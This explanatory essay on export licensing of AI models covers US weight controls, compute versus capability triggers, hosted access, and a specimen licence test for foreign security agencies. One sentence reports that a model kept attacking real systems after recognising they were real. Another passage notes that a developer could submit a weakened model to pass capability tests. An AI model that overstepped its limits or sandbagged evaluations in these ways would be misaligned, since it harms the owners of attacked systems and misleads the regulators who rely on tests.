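A chip supplier can withhold the next delivery from a customer who breaks the rules, but a developer that has handed over an AI model's weights has much less to withhold. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) reports that BIS feared evasion more with weights than with chips, because copied weights can be sent anywhere in the world instantly.

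### Weights, hosted access and customised versions

A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. With this hosted access, the developer can see customers' requests and close their accounts.

Suppose a security agency starts to misuse a hosted model, and the provider has a 25% chance of noticing in any month. On average it notices after

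1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 months.

If officials take another month to order a suspension of hosted access, the misuse lasts about five months. If the agency holds the weights, detecting the misuse doesn't stop it, and it could continue until the model is obsolete, perhaps three years later. Officials could therefore reasonably license hosted access for an agency and refuse it the weights on the same evidence. If one licence covered both, the provider could get approval for hosted access and then hand over the weights.

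Customised versions of a model also need a separate licensing decision. A developer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on material for a particular job. A general model might translate a minority's dialect badly, but after fine-tuning on a few thousand intercepted messages, it might translate the dialect well enough for police to search everything the minority writes. Officials who approved the general model would not have considered that risk.

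Export licences don't suit the publication of model weights. Under the EU and British criteria, officials assess what a particular buyer might do, but anyone can download published weights. Officials could decide only whether everyone should have the model, and that decision belongs under a different law.

### The American control on model weights

The United States has tried once to license model weights. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose weights the developer has not published. The control excluded models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

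An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so reaching the threshold takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work by one chip,

or about 2.9 million days. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would need about 96 days. A cluster of 760, the size at which the November 2026 control on rented computing begins, would need more than ten years. The two thresholds are therefore far apart, and a Chinese company could need a licence to rent a cluster that could not produce a model covered by 4E091 in any useful time.

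BIS required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, or to transfer them to someone else within a country. It presumed denial for companies based outside the United States and the 18 listed allies. Gibson Dunn reports a presumption of approval for allied companies, but the rule's paragraph on weights contains only the presumption of denial. The difference would seldom have mattered, because a licence exception covered allied companies that stored the weights securely, even in most countries outside the allied group. For example, a French company could have held the weights in a secure data centre in Poland without a licence, but a Polish company applying to hold them there would have faced a presumption of denial.

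BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American controls. A foreign developer that used such chips could have needed an American licence to send its own model to a neighbouring country. Gibson Dunn calls the scope "breathtaking" and doubts that all foreign developers would have known about the claim or accepted it.

Hosted access to models was much less restricted than the export of their weights. In its conditions for approved data centres, BIS stated that API access to models was not prohibited, and that this would change only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. An interior ministry that could not obtain a model's weights could therefore still have used the model through an API. The data centre would have had to keep usage logs and prevent its equipment from supporting unlawful surveillance.

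BIS did try to stop customers from extracting the weights through a hosted service. Approved data centres had to limit how fast information could leave by each interface. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow, well-defined API. For weights that fill one terabyte, that rate is

10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

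If one conversation produces 400 bytes of text a second, about 160 simultaneous conversations would exceed the limit. Nearly every popular service would have needed the narrow API, but providers could at least have calculated this themselves.

Nobody learned how well any of this worked, because BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, though the control on weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to review the announcement. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Members could then have used a special procedure to vote the policy down. The department had argued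 that it was only describing how it would use its discretion.

BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, along with its claim over weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight. The American record therefore contains detailed rules for licensing weights but no decisions made under them.

### What should trigger a licence

BIS treated training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as "a reasonable proxy" for what the model can do. This trigger is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and an auditor can compare it with the developer's chip records. The developer also can't lower it by making the model perform badly on a test.

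But training compute becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. If developers halve the computing needed for a given result each year, matching a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train will take only 5 × 10²⁵ two years later, which is below the threshold. A developer can also make a small model more capable by training it on a larger one's answers. Users can improve a finished model without adding to the training total by giving it search tools or letting it work longer on each problem.

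The number of operations used to fine-tune a model can be a poor measure of the danger this creates. BIS let approved data centres fine-tune a controlled model for foreign customers using up to 25% as many operations as its original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance would be 5 × 10²⁵. If teaching the model a minority's dialect took 10²⁰ operations, it would use one part in 500,000 of the allowance.

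BIS did include capability in a second test. The control excluded any model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. So if a Chinese developer published a stronger model, some American weights could become exempt. This makes sense, since there is little point in restricting capabilities that anyone can download.

Gibson Dunn summarises this as an exclusion for closed models less powerful than the best open one. The rule compares operations instead, so the two tests can give different results. In the table, officials estimate that matching the best published model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The capability trigger requires a licence for any closed model that outperforms the best published one.

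| Closed model | Training operations | Performance against the best published model | Under 4E091 | Under the capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model trained with old methods | 4 × 10²⁶ | Equal | Controlled | Free |
| Efficient new model | 8 × 10²⁵ | Better | Free | Controlled |
| Small model for searching messages | 10²⁴ | Much worse | Free | Free |

Under 4E091, the first two results are the wrong way round. The efficient model also casts doubt on the official estimate, because its developer evidently needed far less than 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The rule doesn't specify whose methods determine how many operations someone "needs". If officials used the figure for a wasteful developer, say 5 × 10²⁶, the large model would also fall outside the control, and they would have narrowed an apparently fixed rule without amending it.

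The choice of benchmarks also leaves room for discretion. BIS referred to an "aggregate" of benchmarks in one part of the rule and an "average" in another. An aggregate could give extra weight to tests of hacking, whereas a simple average would count them the same as tests of school mathematics.

A capability trigger relies on tests that can be unreliable. Suppose a licence is required when a model can break into at least half of a set of simulated company networks without help. The score will depend on the tools and time that the testers give the model, and the tests will go out of date as defences improve. A developer that wants to avoid the licence could also supply a weakened version for testing. An independent tester would reduce this risk but would need access to the developer's most valuable secrets.

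The two triggers work better in sequence. Training compute can determine which developers must submit a model for testing, and the test results can determine whether exports need a licence. Officials should also be able to require testing of a smaller model if they have evidence that it is unusually capable, and to require new tests after major fine-tuning.

Neither trigger covers the small model for searching messages, though it may be exactly what state security in Ruritania wants. When the risk is repression, the buyer matters more than the model's rank. A licence requirement that applies whenever the user is a foreign security body would cover all three models.

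### Private rules and public controls on access

A developer can restrict access to a model even if no law requires it. For example, it might let only approved security firms use a feature that finds weaknesses in software. Its staff would make much the same judgement as licensing officials, since a tool that helps a bank repair its systems can also help an intruder break into them.

The developer has some advantages over a ministry. It understands the feature, sees how customers use it and can close an account within minutes. But it can change its criteria overnight, and it need not explain a refusal unless a contract or the law requires it to. A rejected security firm may be able to appeal only to the developer itself. The developer also earns money from the customers it approves, and may fear losing a large government contract if it asks too many questions.

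A licensing system would give applicants published criteria, written reasons and an appeal, although British officials rarely reverse a refusal on appeal. Courts could review the decision, and members of parliament could question a minister about it. But a ministry would be much slower than a developer, and might favour an ally for diplomatic reasons that a developer could ignore. The developer could approve ordinary customers under its own rules, while foreign security bodies would need a government licence as well as the developer's approval. The developer should remain free to refuse a customer whom officials would accept, since a licence permits an export but doesn't require it.

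Governments already control some access to hosted models, though mostly indirectly. The American rule of November 2026 applies to chips in data centres, but according to Holland & Knight it also covers a data centre whose customer provides AI models to a company from China or another listed country, even if the customer is based elsewhere. If a Chilean software firm rents 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot for a Chinese retailer, the data centre's supplier may need a licence. The exemption for product recommendations wouldn't help, because it excludes systems that generate new content, according to WilmerHale. With 700 H100s, the firm would stay below the threshold and could serve the same retailer with the same model.

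WilmerHale also reports that BIS can now notify individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to particular people or places. The Commerce Department letter that Mayer Brown described in 2026 went further, treating remote access to a model as a controlled release. A company that receives such a letter knows which rules apply to it, but its competitors may be unsure which apply to them.

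A separate US federal review of advanced models examines the models more than their foreign customers. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's V4-Flash are outside the review's scope. It says the review is meant to detect behaviour like that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which kept attacking real systems after recognising that they were real. Such a review can find a dangerous capability, but officials would still need a licensing test to decide which foreign agencies may use it.

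The EU's catch-all control on surveillance technology might cover a model that a company had customised to search intercepted messages, since its main purpose would be covert surveillance. The control would be unlikely to cover a general translation model, even if a ministry used it for the same work. For embargoed destinations, British officials could try to use the military end-use control, but they would probably have to show that answering a customer's requests transfers software or technology, even though the weights never leave the provider's servers. A new licence could avoid that argument by explicitly covering hosted access.

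### A specimen test for a foreign security agency

The following invented test does so. It is written for a government that already applies a clear-risk test to repression and violations of humanitarian law.

1. A provider needs a licence to give a foreign police, intelligence or military body access to a hosted AI model. The same applies to access for anyone acting on that body's behalf.
2. Officials must refuse the licence if there is a clear risk that the user might employ the model, alone or with other systems, to:
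   - identify or track people because of their beliefs, ethnicity, journalism or peaceful political activity
   - search the communications of people whom no court has named in a warrant
   - select targets for attack in violation of international humanitarian law
3. A risk is clear if reliable evidence shows that the prohibited use is a realistic possibility. It need not be likely.
4. The applicant must name every unit that will have access, describe the data it will enter and its legal powers to collect them, and disclose any finding of abuse against it in the past ten years. Officials must refuse an application that lacks this evidence.
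5. The provider must log every request by account. An independent auditor must hold the logs, examine a sample each month and report suspected breaches to officials.
6. Officials must reassess the licence within 30 days if a court, a UN body or the auditor reports misuse, if another unit gains access, if the provider customises the model, or if the user's country enters an armed conflict.
7. The provider must suspend access within 24 hours of an order from officials. Officials must give written reasons, and the provider or user may appeal, but access stays suspended during the appeal.

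The third clause adopts the confidence reading of "clear risk", a stricter standard than many governments apply to weapons. Hosted access makes this strictness easier to justify, because a refused agency can reapply with better evidence and receive the service the same day. The fourth clause specifies what happens when evidence is missing, which the EU and British criteria leave open.

### Translation, surveillance and targeting

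Three Ruritanian agencies now apply. The border police want to translate documents that asylum seekers bring. State security wants to summarise all messages sent in the capital before the election. The army wants to combine reports from drones and informants into a ranked list of buildings to attack.

On an ordinary reading, officials would grant the first application if the border police had a clean record and no way to share their account. They would refuse the second because the model would read the messages of millions of people whom no court has named. Their decision on the third would depend on the army's record and on how its officers check the list before an attack. If earlier strikes hit hospitals because nobody checked the informants' claims, supplying targets faster could make the same failure more frequent.

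An official who wanted to approve more could exploit several words in the test.

| Agency | Word | Narrow reading | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border police, if they later translate intercepted messages | "search" | The model only translates, and officers do the searching | "search, translate, summarise or otherwise process" |
| State security | "named" | One warrant for "all users of the network" names everyone | Require a separate entry for each person, telephone or account |
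| State security | "because of" | The agency tracks protest organisers to keep roads open, whatever their beliefs | Prohibit tracking "in connection with" peaceful political activity |
| Army | "select" | The model ranks buildings, and an officer selects them | "select, rank or help to select" |
| Army | "in violation" | No court has ruled that any earlier strike was unlawful | Require officials to assess credible allegations themselves |

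The phrase "alone or with other systems" already weakens the first reading, because it means the test covers a translation that is part of a search. The longer list of verbs would still leave less room for dispute.

Each fix has a drawback. If officials replace "because of" with "in connection with", the police could struggle to investigate a real assault at a protest. Requiring a separate warrant entry for each account would slow the search for an unknown kidnapper. The last fix would require the kind of assessment that the Court of Appeal found missing in the Saudi case, but officials could make that assessment and still dismiss what they found as isolated incidents. Banning all targeting support would avoid that, but it would also stop allies from using the model to keep civilians off a target list.

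The phrase "realistic possibility" would probably cause the most disagreement. One official might find it realistic that the border police will lend state security a password, while another might call this speculation unless it has happened before. The drafter can't remove the need for judgement without turning the test into a list of forbidden countries or agencies. The licence can at least require each official to record the facts they relied on.

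### Objections

Researchers often work with colleagues from many countries, so they have reason to fear controls on models. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. For 4E091, BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the listed allied countries. A visiting student from elsewhere might not have qualified. The specimen avoids most of this problem because it covers only security bodies and those acting for them. A university that used police funding to improve dialect translation would be a hard case, and officials might need to publish examples of when a funded project counts as work for the police.

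Competing suppliers are a larger problem. If an American or European provider refuses an agency, the agency may turn to a foreign supplier, as it could for chips, or use a published model. Small developers would also find it harder than large ones to afford compliance staff, but most would never need a licence because the specimen applies only to foreign security customers. Officials could provide a standard form for the rest.

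A licence could also give developers a perverse incentive to publish their models' weights. BIS stated in the Diffusion Rule that its conditions for data centres did not prevent the intentional publication of weights. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one ministry could instead have published them without a licence, making them available to that ministry and everyone else. Few companies would give away an expensive model to win one customer, but a company that earned its money from computing or consultancy might. The specimen can't prevent this, so a government worried about it would need separate rules on publication.

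The logs create their own privacy problem. A translation log from the border police would contain asylum seekers' accounts of torture, which a hacker or foreign government might want to read. The specimen has an auditor keep the logs so that the provider and licensing officials don't routinely hold them. The auditor could encrypt the logs and delete them after a fixed period, though deleting them early would make old abuses harder to investigate.

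Sampling limits how much the auditor has to read, but the method matters. If one request in 10,000 is abusive, the chance of finding any abuse in 1,000 random requests is only

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

Suppose instead that the agency has 200 accounts and four of them produce all the abusive requests. An auditor who picks 50 accounts at random and reads everything they sent has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the four. That method finds more abuse but exposes more private material. The auditor could reduce the exposure by reading in full only accounts whose volume or timing looked unusual.

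Security agencies may refuse to let a foreign auditor see their requests to the model. An army, for example, would have good reason not to reveal which buildings it was studying. It could ask for the weights instead and run the model on its own closed network, but officials would then have to predict its conduct for years ahead, without logs or any power to withdraw the model. A legitimate reason for secrecy doesn't reduce the risk of misuse.

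Enforcement is weakest against agencies that hide their identity. A state security agency could open accounts through a translation company, and the provider might see only ordinary business documents. Checks on ownership and payment would catch careless front companies, and the provider could investigate a small translation company that suddenly sent millions of text messages. An agency that can run an adequate published model on its own computers does not need to apply for a licence or hide, so a licence on chips may be the only export control that affects it.
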